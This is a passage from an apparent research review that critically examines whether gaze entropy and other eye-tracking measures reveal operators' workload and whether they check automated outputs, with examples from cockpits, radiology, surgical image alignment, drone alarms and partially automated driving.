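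The GTE values are low given that there are three areas, because the transition matrices include self-transitions. Suppose that someone either stays in the current area or moves to one particular other area. If the values are in bits, moving 3.8 per cent of the time gives a GTE of 0.23, and moving 2.9 per cent of the time gives 0.19. The drop in GTE could therefore mean mainly that students stayed longer in one area, rather than that they followed a more regular route between the tasks. The transition probabilities support this, since students' gaze left the tracking task less often when tracking was difficult, while how often it left the monitoring task did not change.

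Cui and colleagues consider two explanations for the effect of the messages. Students may have looked at the radio panel only when a message arrived, or they may have started checking it in anticipation. The researchers favour anticipation, but neither of their two reasons is convincing. The first is that 12 extra communication trials of 30 seconds each are unlikely to affect an average over 20 minutes. But those trials total six minutes, or 30 per cent of the session.

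The second reason is that looks in response to a message should lower GTE because they are predictable, but they are predictable only to someone who can hear the message. GTE measures how hard it is to predict the student's next look from the current area alone. A message that arrives at an irregular moment and draws the gaze away from the tracking task makes the next look less predictable, which tends to raise GTE. We therefore can't tell from the entropy scores whether the students kept the radio in mind throughout or responded only when a message came.

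The experiment also doesn't test whether students checked the aid's warnings. The aid was 70 per cent reliable throughout, so there was no aid of different reliability to compare it with.

### Why extra demand can move entropy either way

When one part of a task becomes more demanding, people tend to keep their eyes on it. This concentrates their gaze and reduces the number of transitions, so both SGE and GTE fall. The difficult tracking task had this effect, as did strong wind in the first landing study.

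Ayala and colleagues point out that low GTE may mean that a pilot is looking efficiently at what matters, or that she has stopped monitoring everything else. They call the second gaze tunnelling, and measured it by counting spells of at least 10 seconds in which a pilot looked only outside the cockpit. The total time in these spells rose from 35 seconds per landing in light wind to 45 in strong wind, or from about 27 to 31 per cent of the flight. Failed landings seemed to involve longer spells early in the flight, but there were too few failures for a statistical test.

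In the 2024 study, total tunnelling time also rose in the windy flights, from 18 to 28 seconds. Those flights were much longer, so tunnelling's share of flight time rose only from about 10 to 11 per cent. Entropy on the final approach can rise along with total tunnelling time because the total covers the whole flight and depends on its length.

Interruptions have the opposite effect to a single demanding task because they make people look somewhere else. Cui and colleagues suggest that their two manipulations had opposite effects because the radio messages required students to switch tasks and the tracking task did not. A radiologist who has to answer messages while reading a scan might likewise have higher gaze entropy than one absorbed in a difficult scan, though both are under load. The same reasoning might explain the surgical results if an unfamiliar technique makes surgeons search for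 instruments they could normally keep track of. Entropy scores alone can't confirm this because they don't show what the surgeons were looking for.

Anxiety and fatigue could affect gaze entropy even when the task stays the same. A person's goals and knowledge guide their gaze (top-down control), but bright or unexpected objects can also attract it (bottom-up influence). If anxiety weakens top-down control, irrelevant objects may attract more looks and the scan may become less orderly, which would fit the anxious drivers' higher entropy. A tired or worried reviewer could therefore have an unusual entropy score on an easy case.

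### Is there an optimal level of entropy?

The review by Shiferaw and colleagues offers a way to reconcile these results. In an article for Science Trends, they propose that GTE has an optimal range for a given task and visual environment. In their account, too little top-down input lowers GTE, and too much can interfere with scanning and raise GTE above that range. They give the example of new drivers, who look mostly straight ahead because they haven't yet learned when to check the mirrors.

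Ayala and colleagues cite the same review but argue the opposite, that top-down control lowers entropy. In their view, goals and knowledge make scanning more structured and less dispersed, while salient objects make it more random. On this account, lower entropy in strong wind shows that pilots were exerting more top-down control, whereas the account in Science Trends is that low GTE is a sign of too little. The two interpretations can't both be right about the same fall in entropy, and the entropy scores don't show which is.

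The idea of an optimal entropy also fits almost any result if researchers choose the optimum after seeing the results. In the first landing study, entropy fell and performance got worse. In the second, entropy rose on the final approach and performance got better. Both results fit if the optimum for landing is higher than most of these pilots' scores. In a chemical plant control room, successful operators had lower entropy than unsuccessful ones, according to Lee and Jung's summary of work by Bhavsar and colleagues. This result fits if the optimum there is low.

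Researchers would have to specify the optimum in advance to make the proposal testable. They could measure GTE and detection rates in one group of radiologists, find the GTE range with the best detection, and then test a second group on similar cases. If the proposal is right, radiologists in the second group whose GTE is above or below that range will do worse. If detection in that group improved steadily with GTE, or had no relation to it, the proposal would be wrong for that task.

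A different experiment could test the claim that too little top-down input lowers GTE. Researchers could give two groups the same display but tell only one where the useful information would appear. If the claim is right, the uninformed group should have a lower GTE. If that group has a higher one, the claim is wrong, at least for that display. The anxious drivers don't provide such a test. The Science Trends article says that anxiety, stress, fatigue, intoxication and illness alter gaze entropy, but not which of them involve too little top-down input and which too much.

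### Wider gaze and slower answers

These tests need a measure of performance that does not itself affect entropy, so response time is a poor choice. Lee and Jung asked 16 engineering students questions about a prototype display for managing nuclear power plant accidents. The students had trained on the display but had no experience of such systems. Across 240 trials, longer response times were correlated with more dispersed gaze, measured by heat-map entropy (correlation of 0.595). Lee and Jung concluded that heat-map entropy is sensitive to workload.

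But a person who takes longer has time to look at more places, and heat-map entropy rises by one bit when the number of separate, equally viewed spots doubles. We would therefore expect entropy to correlate with response time even if load had no effect on how people scan. The 240 trials also came from only 16 people, so they were not 240 independent observations.

The differences between question types are more informative, and they don't support the researchers' conclusion. Students rated questions about whether a variable was rising or falling as the easiest, and questions about predicting what the system would do as the hardest. Yet the easiest questions had the highest average entropy, 16.46 compared with 16.18 for the hardest. They also took the longest to answer, 6.9 seconds on average against 4.0, perhaps because people have to watch a value for some time before they can tell which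 way it is moving. In this experiment, entropy rose with the time people spent looking, not with how difficult they found the question.

### Pupils, blinks and fixation duration

Eye trackers also record other signs of load, including pupil size. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, but they also widen in dim light. In an earlier analysis of the drone experiment, Maeng, Itoh and their colleagues found that pupil size differed significantly only between the two types of map. Pupils were larger in people who had both a satellite map and prior information about the area, which the researchers link to a higher load. But satellite photographs are often darker than road maps, so brightness could explain at least part of the difference. An experimenter would have to match the brightness of the displays to separate the two explanations.

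People tend to blink less when a visual task is demanding. Ayala and colleagues (2024) found this in pilots, whose blink rate on the final approach fell from about 17 a minute in calm air to 16 in strong wind. But the phase of flight had a much larger effect than the wind. Pilots blinked about 37 times a minute on the base leg, when they were turning towards the runway, and 15 times a minute on the leg before it. An analyst who didn't know which leg the pilot was flying could easily mistake a change of phase for a large change in load.

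Fixation duration is also ambiguous. Fixations may last longer when the material is harder to process, but skilled people often need less time for the same material. In the first landing study, Ayala and colleagues found that strong wind lengthened fixations on the horizon but had no significant effect on those in the other nine areas. Averaging fixation duration over the whole display could have hidden the effect.

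The number of fixations per second has not given consistent results either. *Estimating Pilots’ Cognitive Load From Ocular Parameters Through Simulation and In-Flight Studies* (Babu, JeevithaShree and colleagues, 2019) found that military pilots fixated more often when a target-tracking task became harder. Tole and colleagues had found no change in fixation rate when military pilots landed in turbulence.

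These measures are useful alongside entropy because different things distort them. Screen brightness affects pupil size but doesn't enter the entropy formulas, while the researcher's choice of areas affects entropy but not pupil size. *Eye tracking in the cockpit* (Glaholt, 2014) reviewed more than 60 years of aircrew research and found strong links between eye movements and workload, but those links don't provide a rule for interpreting one person's score. In the 2024 landing study, blinking and the pilots' own ratings both suggested that wind increased their workload, and entropy on the final approach rose. In the helicopter study, brain activity and ratings suggested that emergencies increased workload, but entropy fell.

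### What a change in entropy can support

A change in entropy is easiest to interpret when the researcher knows what each area contains, how long the person spent on the task and which part of the task became harder. If strong wind makes the runway more important, and a pilot's entropy falls while her dwell time on the runway rises, the researcher can reasonably conclude that the wind drew her gaze there. The researcher would still need other evidence, such as ratings or performance on a second task, to conclude that her cognitive load rose. Comparing her with her own record on similar landings would also avoid the large differences between people.

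Without that knowledge, the same change can have opposite explanations. Suppose a radiologist's SGE falls from 1.5 bits to 0.92. She may have a difficult case and be making 80 per cent of her fixations on the scan, with 10 per cent each on the AI tool's score and its explanation panel. Or her load may be low because she is bored by a run of easy cases, and she is making 80 per cent of her fixations on the score and only 10 per cent on the scan.

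A hospital also cannot measure once how gaze entropy responds to cognitive load and apply the result everywhere. If it used difficult scans to raise load, it might find that entropy falls as load rises. It would then mistake the higher entropy of a radiologist whose colleagues kept interrupting her for a sign of low load.

Difficult scans and interruptions could also occur together and hide each other's effects on SGE. Cui and colleagues found no clear interaction between tracking difficulty and message frequency. If the two effects simply add up, average SGE would have been about 0.65 both for the students with the most to do (difficult tracking and 16 messages) and for those with the least (easy tracking and 4 messages). Anyone judging load by SGE alone would have thought the two groups equally busy.

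## Does gaze entropy show whether an automated output was checked?

Even if gaze entropy is a poor gauge of workload, it would be useful if it separated reviewers who checked an output from those who didn't. The closest thing to a direct test is *Misjudging the Machine* (Cho, Taylor and Unberath, 2024), an image-guided surgery study that recorded where people looked while they judged how well software had aligned two medical images. People made smaller errors when they fixated more often and for longer, but neither stationary gaze entropy (SGE) nor gaze transition entropy (GTE) was significantly related to error.

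### Judging an alignment

In 2D/3D registration, software matches a CT scan taken before an operation to an x-ray taken during it, which shows the surgical team where their instruments are relative to the anatomy. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* points out that an error at this stage corrupts every later step, however good the planning or the robot. Nobody knows the true alignment during surgery, so the software can't detect its own errors and a person has to inspect the result.

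Participants saw an x-ray with an outline computed from the CT scan drawn over it. If the alignment is right, the outline follows the edges in the x-ray. One version of the display showed only the outline, another added circles around places where the outline and the x-ray might not match, and a third added arrows from the outline to features that might fit it better. Everyone used all three versions, in random order, and assessed 12 x-rays without zooming or panning, which the display did not allow. The researchers had simulated the alignments, so they knew the true error in each.

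Cho and colleagues recruited 22 people but analysed only 10, because the eye tracker lost too much of the others' gaze, often when they shifted position or wore glasses. All the recruits had some background in medical imaging or image processing, but the paper doesn't report their level of experience or whether any of them worked in surgery. In the published peer reviews, one reviewer called this information critical, since the paper cites evidence that experts and novices look at medical images differently. In reply, Cho and colleagues gave only the general background.

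| Measure | Change in error | p-value | Effect of circles | Effect of arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation count | −0.219 | 0.016 | +0.054 | +0.050 |
| Fixation duration | −0.220 | 0.022 | +0.067 | +0.053 |
| SGE | −0.074 | 0.216 | +0.054 | +0.031 (not significant) |
| GTE | +0.007 | 0.943 | +0.054 | +0.012 (not significant) |

The gaze measures and the error both run from 0 to 1 in the paper's plots, so a coefficient of −0.22 means the predicted error was about 0.22 lower at the top of the fixation scale than at the bottom. The last two columns compare each display with the plain outline.

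With ten people, a non-significant result is weak evidence that entropy is unrelated to error. The standard errors that Cho and colleagues report imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for GTE of about −0.18 to 0.19, so its effect could be nearly as large as that of fixation count. The two significant results are also uncertain, because the researchers ran four tests and neither p-value is below the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.0125.

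The comparison also gave the fixation measures an advantage. The researchers divided each image into square patches and gave fixations more weight where the x-ray and the CT projection matched worse. The entropy formulas in the paper have no such weights, so a person who studied three mismatched patches would get the same entropy scores as one who studied three well-matched patches in the same way.

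Even the weighted measures don't isolate good checking. They are totals, so they also go up when a person looks at everything for longer, not just at the mismatches. They may also go up with the size of the misalignment, since a worse alignment produces larger weights and the paper doesn't mention rescaling them for each image. If large misalignments were also easier to judge, the weighted measures could predict error even if people looked at all the images in the same way.

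Cho and colleagues suggest that entropy was unrelated to error because the cues appeared all at once, so each person decided where and when to look. This is plausible, because two people can inspect the same mismatches by very different routes. They propose revealing the cues one at a time, in order of severity, which might make entropy more comparable between people. But if the display determines where and when people look, entropy will mostly reflect the order in which the cues appear.

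Adding circles to the display raised GTE from 0.173 to 0.227, or by nearly a third. Measured GTE tends to rise with the number of fixations when there are many patches and few fixations, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because arrows increased the weighted fixation count almost as much as circles did and had no significant effect on GTE. If a hospital added circles to its display and its reviewers' entropy rose, it couldn't infer that they were checking better.

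The researchers had asked everyone to check the alignment, and there was no AI verdict that people could simply accept. In a follow-up study, *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, Cho, Do and colleagues (2025) trained a model to accept or reject alignments and showed its verdicts to five people with engineering backgrounds. In one condition, participants also saw a heat map and an indication of whether the model was certain.

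After weighting the results by how often the model was right and wrong, the researchers estimated that people judged correctly 55 per cent of the time without the model, 71 per cent with its verdicts and 68 per cent with verdicts and explanations. The model alone was right 76 per cent of the time. About 72 per cent of the alignments deserved rejection, so someone who rejected every one without looking would have been more accurate than people were in any of the three conditions. People often failed to override the model when it was wrong. Because the researchers didn't track gaze, it is unknown whether the people who followed a wrong verdict had looked at the mismatch. They name gaze tracking as a next step.

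### Entropy and trust in the automation

In *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026) compared entropy with trust instead of error. They reanalysed recordings of people doing the same simulated flight tasks that Cui and colleagues used. Higher entropy was associated with higher performance-based trust in the automation, but not with process-based or purpose-based trust.

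*Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust* (Sato, Islam and colleagues, 2022) uses Lee and Moray's distinction between three kinds of trust. Performance-based trust depends on what the automation does, for example whether its warning light is usually right. Process-based trust depends on how the automation works, and purpose-based trust depends on what its designers intended it for. Participants in the experiment rated 13 statements covering all three kinds after each 20-minute session.

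These ratings measure an attitude, and people with the same attitude can behave in opposite ways. One person may trust a warning light because she has checked it many times and found it right, while another may trust it and therefore never check it.

The second pattern seems to be more common in these tasks. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people with higher performance-based trust looked less at the task the automation was helping with. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review, also describes monitoring as falling when trust rises. It adds that attempts to infer trust from the location and pattern of eye movements have given inconsistent results.

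Higher entropy could go with less checking. Suppose a person gives 60 per cent of her looks to tracking, 30 per cent to the gauges that the automation monitors and 10 per cent to the radio. Her SGE is 1.30 bits. If she comes to trust the automation and shifts some of her looks from the gauges to the radio, so that the shares become 60, 20 and 20 per cent, her SGE rises to 1.37 bits.

People may also trust a system more and look less over time. In *Automation to Autonomy*, Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025) had 75 people work with a signalling system that was 70 per cent reliable. Over three sessions, performance-based trust rose and participants looked less at the monitoring task. The researchers suggest that experience can help people match their trust to the system's capability. But when a system's reliability is constant, more trust is an improvement only if people trusted it too little at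 first.

The areas of interest in these studies are also too broad to capture verification. Some warnings in these tasks are false alarms, so a person has to look from the red light to the gauges to verify a warning. In the 2022 experiment by Sato and colleagues, as in the work by Cui and colleagues, the light and the gauges belonged to a single area. A look from one to the other stays within that area, so an entropy score calculated from such areas can't show whether anyone verified a warning.

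Task difficulty could also produce the correlation with trust. Harder tracking lowered both entropies in the study by Cui and colleagues, and it lowered performance-based trust in the 2022 experiment, though only among participants who weren't told to put tracking first. If researchers pooled easy and hard sessions, entropy and trust would be correlated even if trust didn't affect scanning.

### Where wider scanning goes with better performance

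In some tasks, people with higher entropy do perform better. In *Strategic Gaze*, Cao and Sweetser (2026) tracked the gaze of 32 first-time players of the computer card game *Slay the Spire*. The 16 who defeated the final opponent had an average normalised SGE of 0.83, against 0.80 for the 16 who didn't. Their transition entropy was 0.76, against 0.74. Both differences were statistically significant.

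Cao and Sweetser's transition entropy, however, is the entropy of pairs of areas, as in the early cockpit studies, so it roughly equals SGE plus GTE rather than GTE alone. Based on the rounded averages, the winners' GTE was higher by at most about 0.07 bits, out of a maximum of 2.3. Much of the winners' higher transition entropy may therefore come from looking more widely.

Cao and Sweetser cite similar results from other studies. Football referees had higher gaze entropy when they made correct decisions. In an air-traffic control task, people with higher SGE responded more accurately, and the better-performing novices had higher SGE and GTE. Cao and Sweetser stress that the relationship depends on the task and don't conclude that high entropy is good in general.

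In all these tasks, the useful information appears to be spread across the display or the scene. A player of *Slay the Spire* needs to know what the opponent will do next, which cards she holds, how much energy she has left to play them and whether a potion would help. The researchers also drew areas of interest only around the six game elements that attracted the most gaze, so anyone who looked evenly across those areas was looking at things that mattered.

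In the alignment task, the patches covered the whole image, but the most informative were those where the outline and the x-ray disagreed. Suppose 3 of 16 patches contain a mismatch. A reviewer who divides her looks equally among all 16 has an SGE of 4 bits and gives 19 per cent of her looks to the mismatches. If she divided them equally among only the three mismatched patches, her SGE would fall to 1.58 bits, even though she would have inspected the evidence more closely. But she has to find the mismatches first, so a good check of an image probably starts wide and then narrows. A single entropy score for the whole case combines the two phases.

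The game results also don't establish that wide scanning helps people win. A player with no potions has little reason to look at the potion panel, and may also be more likely to lose. Cao and Sweetser acknowledge that winning depends on many things besides gaze, including the cards a player has collected.

### Measuring repeated sequences

GTE captures only one step at a time. Recurrence analysis, a method from the study of dynamical systems, can detect longer patterns. It compares every look in a recording with every other look and marks the pairs that fell in the same area. If looks 20, 21 and 22 visited the same areas in the same order as looks 5, 6 and 7, the three matches form a repeated sequence. The recurrence rate is the share of all pairs that match. Determinism is the share of matches that belong to repeated sequences.

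A reviewer who returns to the evidence after every look elsewhere has the same GTE whether she strictly alternates between the other two areas or tosses a coin to choose between them. The average length of her repeated sequences differs, because a repeated sequence continues to the end of the recording if she alternates, while repeated sequences average five looks if she tosses a coin.

Determinism is less helpful here. In a long recording, determinism is about 67 per cent for strict alternation and 83 per cent for the coin (counting sequences of two or more looks), because strict alternation produces more isolated matches on the evidence. Anyone who took determinism as a measure of orderliness would wrongly conclude that the coin was more orderly than strict alternation.

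Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar (2026), in *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR*, applied recurrence analysis to the gaze of 35 people working in a simulated military command centre to protect a convoy. The participants were recruited from student cadets and a student veterans' association. The researchers divided the main map display into 21 areas. The software also used the gaze record to show a warning when a participant wasn't looking at a critical event, such as the loss of a drone. In one condition, a sound accompanied the warning.

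Participants scored lower when their repeated sequences were longer on average, and higher when those lengths varied more. Performance peaked at moderate levels of recurrence rate and determinism. Jei and colleagues conclude that a changing situation calls for scanning that is both structured and flexible. However, they selected the measures by stepwise regression, which searches the data for the predictors that fit best, so the pattern needs confirmation in a new sample. The alerts also make the pattern harder to interpret, because participants who missed an event received a cue that drew their gaze and so changed the record.

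The penalty for long repeated sequences may not apply to reviewers. A commander who repeats the same round of looks may miss a new threat, but a radiologist who follows the same checklist on every scan may be less likely to skip a region. Recurrence analysis also shares entropy's main weakness as a test of verification, because it uses only whether two looks fell in the same area, not which area.

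### Keeping the names of the areas

A transition matrix shows which areas the gaze moved between, information that entropy discards. Cao and Sweetser reported individual transitions as well as entropies, and the transitions are easier to interpret. After looking at the opponent's status, winners looked next at their own cards 7 percentage points more often than losers did. After looking at the potions, they did so 9 points more often. Losers more often looked back and forth between the opponent's status and its next move. The researchers suggest that winners were connecting what they saw to what they could do about it, though they report no significance tests for these transitions.

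The reviewer's relevant gaze transitions are those between the output and the evidence for it. The areas of interest must be small enough to show whether she looked from each outline to the matching part of the scan. Someone who spends most of the time looking at the scan will often look there from the panel by chance, so the researcher should also compare the transition count with counts from shuffled versions of the same record.

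The order and timing of looks also matter. A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the tool's score can form her own opinion, while one who sees the score first may look only for whatever would confirm it, though both might spend a minute on the scan. A look at the scan after she has pressed "approve" can't have informed the approval, but it still counts towards entropy if the recording continues until the next case. A better index would count only the time spent on the relevant evidence before the decision, and would separate time before the output appeared from time after it.

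Even labelled transitions have more than one explanation. In the game, repeatedly returning to the same information was associated with losing, and Cao and Sweetser suggest that those players were re-checking because they hadn't formed a stable picture of the opponent. Frequent looks between an outline and the scan could also indicate confusion.

Software can record some verification without an eye tracker. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes a task in which a simulated system judged whether satellite data showed troops, and was right 67 or 84 per cent of the time. Participants could accept the system's classification or review it, which opened three pieces of satellite data and the system's stated confidence. A log of those choices shows whether a participant opened the evidence for each output, and a gaze record could add which of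 the three pieces they looked at. But people may check less when checking takes an extra click, so the log might underestimate how often they would check evidence already on the screen.

The alignment task would suit a test of labelled transitions, because researchers who simulate the alignments know where the mismatches are. They could show people alignments with a model's verdict on each, including some bad alignments that the model wrongly accepts, and record whether each person looked at the worst mismatch before answering. If most people who accepted the bad alignments never looked there, a display that directed their gaze might help. If they looked there as much as the people who rejected them, the problem would be recognising the mismatch or overruling the model.

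## Do operators look at alarms and warnings, and do they verify them?

Operators tend to look at warnings less as the warnings become familiar. Even when they look at a warning, they may not check whether it is right. In some experiments, people opened all the evidence they needed to refute automated advice and then followed the advice anyway. Alarms can be harder to check than the alignments in the surgery studies, because they arrive while the operator is doing something else and may leave only seconds to decide.

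### Noticing, reading and verifying

Suppose an operator is supervising four delivery drones, and her screen shows a message that a rotor on drone 3 has failed. She can notice the message, read it, and verify it by looking at the rotor reading in drone 3's panel. A researcher needs different evidence from the gaze record to show that she did each of these.

If an operator looks at a warning message soon after it appears, she has probably noticed it. If she doesn't, she may still have noticed it from a tone or out of the corner of her eye.

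Reading requires fixations on the words, and a single fixation of 200 milliseconds is probably too short for an operator to read a new ten-word message. If she has seen the message many times, she may recognise it from its colour and position, but she could then miss a detail that has changed, such as the drone's number.

To verify a rotor alarm, an operator has to look at the rotor reading after the alarm appears and before she responds. She looks at that reading from time to time anyway, so a researcher should compare how soon she looks at it after an alarm with how soon she would without one. She can tell whether a rotor is on or off from one fixation, but to check an alarm about a battery that is draining too fast, she has to look at the battery level at least twice, some time apart.

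A system can also miss a fault and show no alarm, or show a green light like the one in Cui and colleagues' experiment. The only gaze evidence that operators are verifying is then whether they keep looking at the readings without being prompted.

### Judging reliance on drone alarms

Researchers usually judge over-reliance and under-reliance by the outcome of the decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this the traditional view and notes that it captures little of how people behave while they decide. Schemmer and colleagues instead compare a person's answers before and after the advice, and give credit for switching from a wrong answer to a correct recommendation. But the person gets the same credit whether or not they checked anything before switching.

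In *RelEYEance*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of verification in people's eye movements during a drone-monitoring task in which an AI suggested alarms. They built a model of how far each person relied on the suggestions. Gaze patterns related to verification distinguished appropriate reliance from over-reliance and under-reliance, and influenced task performance. The researchers report that in a second user study, the model reliably detected over-reliance and under-reliance while people were still working. They suggest that software could use the model to send intervention messages.

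Wu and colleagues define appropriate reliance as a suitable trade-off between deciding quickly and verifying the AI's suggestions, so a person can check too much as well as too little. Suppose that checking an alarm takes 2 seconds and responding to a false one wastes 30. If one alarm in 10 is false, an operator who never checks loses an average of 3 seconds per alarm, while one who always checks loses 2, assuming that a check always exposes a false alarm. If only one alarm in 20 is false, never checking costs 1.5 seconds and is the faster policy. The same gaze record, with no look at the evidence, would then indicate over-reliance on the first system and a reasonable saving of time on the second. (If a mistake could crash a drone, checking would be worthwhile at much lower rates of false alarms.)

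The significance of the model's success depends on how researchers define over-reliance. If they count every response an operator makes without looking at the evidence, a gaze model will detect over-reliance almost by definition. A test with deliberately false alarms would be more informative, because an operator who accepts one has made a mistake regardless of where she looked. If over-reliance is rare, most of the model's flags may also be wrong. For example, if 10 responses in 100 are over-reliant, and a model catches 80 per cent of those but also flags 20 per cent of the others, it will flag 8 responses correctly and 18 wrongly.

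Related work by the same group shows why operators need help deciding where to look. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, describe a display with four drones and eight readings for each, including speed, battery level and whether the rotors work. They used simulated users to train software to choose which of the 32 readings to highlight. At each step, a model of human gaze chose which reading the simulated user looked at, and the user's belief about that reading became correct.

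The software lost points for every false belief, weighted 100 for a rotor's state and 1 for the distance to a drone's target. It also lost 500 points for each highlight on the screen, so a highlight that corrected a false belief about a rotor in one step was worthwhile only if the belief would otherwise have lasted more than five steps.

In one example, the software highlighted a rotor that had started working again and removed the highlight once the simulated user had looked at it. In other cases, it failed to highlight a reading when a highlight would probably have helped. Klößner and colleagues call these results preliminary and plan tests with real users. A real user might glance at the rotor reading without taking it in. If the software counted that glance as understanding, it would remove the highlight too early.

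Highlights also make it harder to use gaze as evidence of verification. Wu and Feit (2025) studied how highlights affect gaze in a drone-monitoring task, and note that they can guide attention but also disrupt it (*Understanding and Predicting Temporal Visual Attention Influenced by Dynamic Highlights*). If the display highlights the rotor reading whenever a rotor alarm appears, the operator may look at the reading because it is highlighted, not because she doubts the alarm.

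### Long looks at advice

Some researchers treat the time a person spends looking at advice as a measure of reliance on it. Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, expected reliance to rise with looking time, partly because people tend to look longer at the option they end up choosing. In their block-structure experiment, which Cao and colleagues later reanalysed, participants filled in a grid of 16 squares. The AI's suggestion appeared only after they had entered four, which encouraged them to form their own opinion first.

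The correlation between the share of gaze on the suggestion and agreement with it was 0.19 for both the easier top views and the harder bottom views, so the share of gaze accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in agreement. Both papers nevertheless describe this correlation as strong. The share of gaze correlated more strongly with people's own ratings of how much they had relied on the AI, at 0.30 and 0.37.

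Even the weak correlation is uncertain, because the test treated 347 trials from only 35 people as if they were independent. With 35 independent observations, a correlation of 0.19 would not be statistically significant.

Agreement is also a poor measure of reliance in this task. Participants got 99 per cent of the squares right on the top view in a practice round without the AI, so someone who ignored a perfect AI on such problems would still have agreed with it almost completely. Someone who ignored the poor AI and solved every problem correctly would have agreed with it on 49 per cent of the squares, the share it got right. Participants' agreement averaged 55 per cent, which suggests that they rejected most of its errors.

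Yet they looked at the poor AI's suggestions for nearly as long. In the last part of each trial, they spent an average of 14 per cent of fixation time on the suggestion with the poor AI and 18 per cent with the perfect one. In the period just after the suggestion appeared, the figures were 12 and 13 per cent. Cao and Huang found no significant overall effect of the AI's accuracy on gaze, but their groups were small.

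A long look at a suggestion can be a sign of reliance because a person copying it has to keep looking at it. In this task, each click changed the colour of one square, so someone copying would probably look back and forth between the suggestion and their own grid. Someone checking the suggestion would look back and forth between it and the picture of the blocks. Even looks between the suggestion and the grid are ambiguous, since a person who has finished their own answer might be checking where the two differ.

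On top views, the share of gaze on the AI's suggestion rose from 9 per cent just after it appeared to about 17 per cent later in the trial. On bottom views, it was 17 per cent throughout. People may have answered the easy top views themselves and then used the AI to check their answers, but turned to it immediately for help with the hard bottom views.

Cao and colleagues used such patterns to predict agreement before the person gave a final answer. Their predictors included gaze shifts from the person's grid to the suggestion, but they did not separately measure shifts between the suggestion and the picture, which would be the closest measure of verification. They report reliable predictions halfway through the task, even for new users. This is probably optimistic, because they chose the predictors using data from all the trials, including those of the people they later tested the model on.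 One of the predictors was how closely the person's early answer already matched the AI's, which software can calculate without an eye tracker.

### People who open the evidence and still follow wrong advice

People can over-rely on an automated aid even when they check its output. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had participants supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and participants could check a diagnosis by opening the relevant readings. Some of those who followed a wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed to check it, but others had opened everything that would have refuted it and still followed it.

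The experiment measured access by mouse clicks, not gaze, so it doesn't show whether people looked at the readings they opened. The experimenters suggest that the people who opened everything may have understood that the readings contradicted the aid and discounted them, or may have processed the readings so inattentively that they never noticed the contradiction. They compare this inattentive processing to looking without seeing.

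Eye tracking couldn't easily distinguish a person who discounts a tank level from one who fails to register it, because both might fixate it for half a second. Asking them afterwards what the level was would help. If someone remembers the correct number and knows that it conflicts with the aid's diagnosis, she saw the contradiction and went with the aid.

For the same reason, a model like RelEYEance could misclassify someone who checks the evidence but still accepts wrong advice. Her gaze would move from the advice to the evidence before she responded, as it should. A gaze record can identify people who never consulted the evidence, but those who consulted it without effect can be identified by their wrong answers.

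### What happens when warnings repeat

People respond less to a stimulus when it repeats, which psychologists call habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2018) used an eye tracker and a brain scanner together to study habituation to computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined over the week and partly recovered between days. It declined less when the appearance of the warnings changed.

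A person who knows what a warning says gains little from reading it again, so looking at it less is not necessarily a mistake. But she may then treat a warning about a malicious program like the many earlier warnings about harmless ones. Changing a warning's appearance may attract looks simply because the new design is unfamiliar, without making anyone check whether the program is safe.

Because the eye-tracking results alone could not show how people behave, the researchers also ran a three-week field experiment with warnings about the permissions that mobile apps request. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance varied. This doesn't show that people verified the warnings, because a person can obey or dismiss a warning automatically.

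*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. These figures are based on how clinicians responded to the alerts, so they don't measure whether clinicians looked at them. A doctor may override a drug interaction alert because she has stopped reading such messages, or because she has read it and knows that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years.

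Gaze could help separate these cases. If an alert warns that a drug could raise a patient's potassium, a doctor who looks at the latest potassium result before overriding has probably checked whether the warning applies. A doctor who looks only at the "override" button hasn't checked at that moment, but she might have read the result a minute earlier, so an eye-tracking study would also have to record gaze before the alert.

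### Drivers supervising partial automation

In a partially automated car, the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) examines how drivers' monitoring changed with experience. In a simulator, 45 people drove the same 25-minute city commute five times, with one or two days between drives. They had a tablet with videos and a quiz within reach. The car warned them if they looked away from the road for more than 5 seconds at a time, or for 10 seconds in total within any 30-second period.

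For 22 of the drivers, the automation handled everything until the end of the last drive. The other 23 encountered five situations per drive that the automation could not handle. Each time, a message and a sound prompted them to take over, 4 seconds before the automation switched off.

Both groups spent around 20 per cent of the time looking away from the road, and this share did not change significantly over the five drives. However, the drivers looked less at the instrument cluster, which showed whether the automation was active, in the fourth drive than in the first. Measuring only the time spent looking away from the road would have missed this change in monitoring. In the group without announced limits, single glances away from the road also seemed to get longer over the first four drives, though the researchers did not test this statistically.

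Nkusi and colleagues suggest that the gaze warnings may have kept the overall share stable. The warnings let drivers look away for up to a third of the time, as long as no single glance was too long. Within that allowance, a driver could replace several short glances with one long one, which is riskier, without changing the total time spent looking away.

About 19 minutes into the last drive, the automation failed without warning. It did not respond to a 10 km/h speed limit sign or to a construction barrier about 50 metres further on. At 30 km/h, a driver had 5.8 seconds between passing the sign and hitting the barrier.

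| Group | Drivers | Intervened only after the sign | Less than 1.5 seconds from a collision | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No announced limits | 22 | 19 | 8 | 2 |
| Announced limits | 23 | 15 | 4 | 1 |

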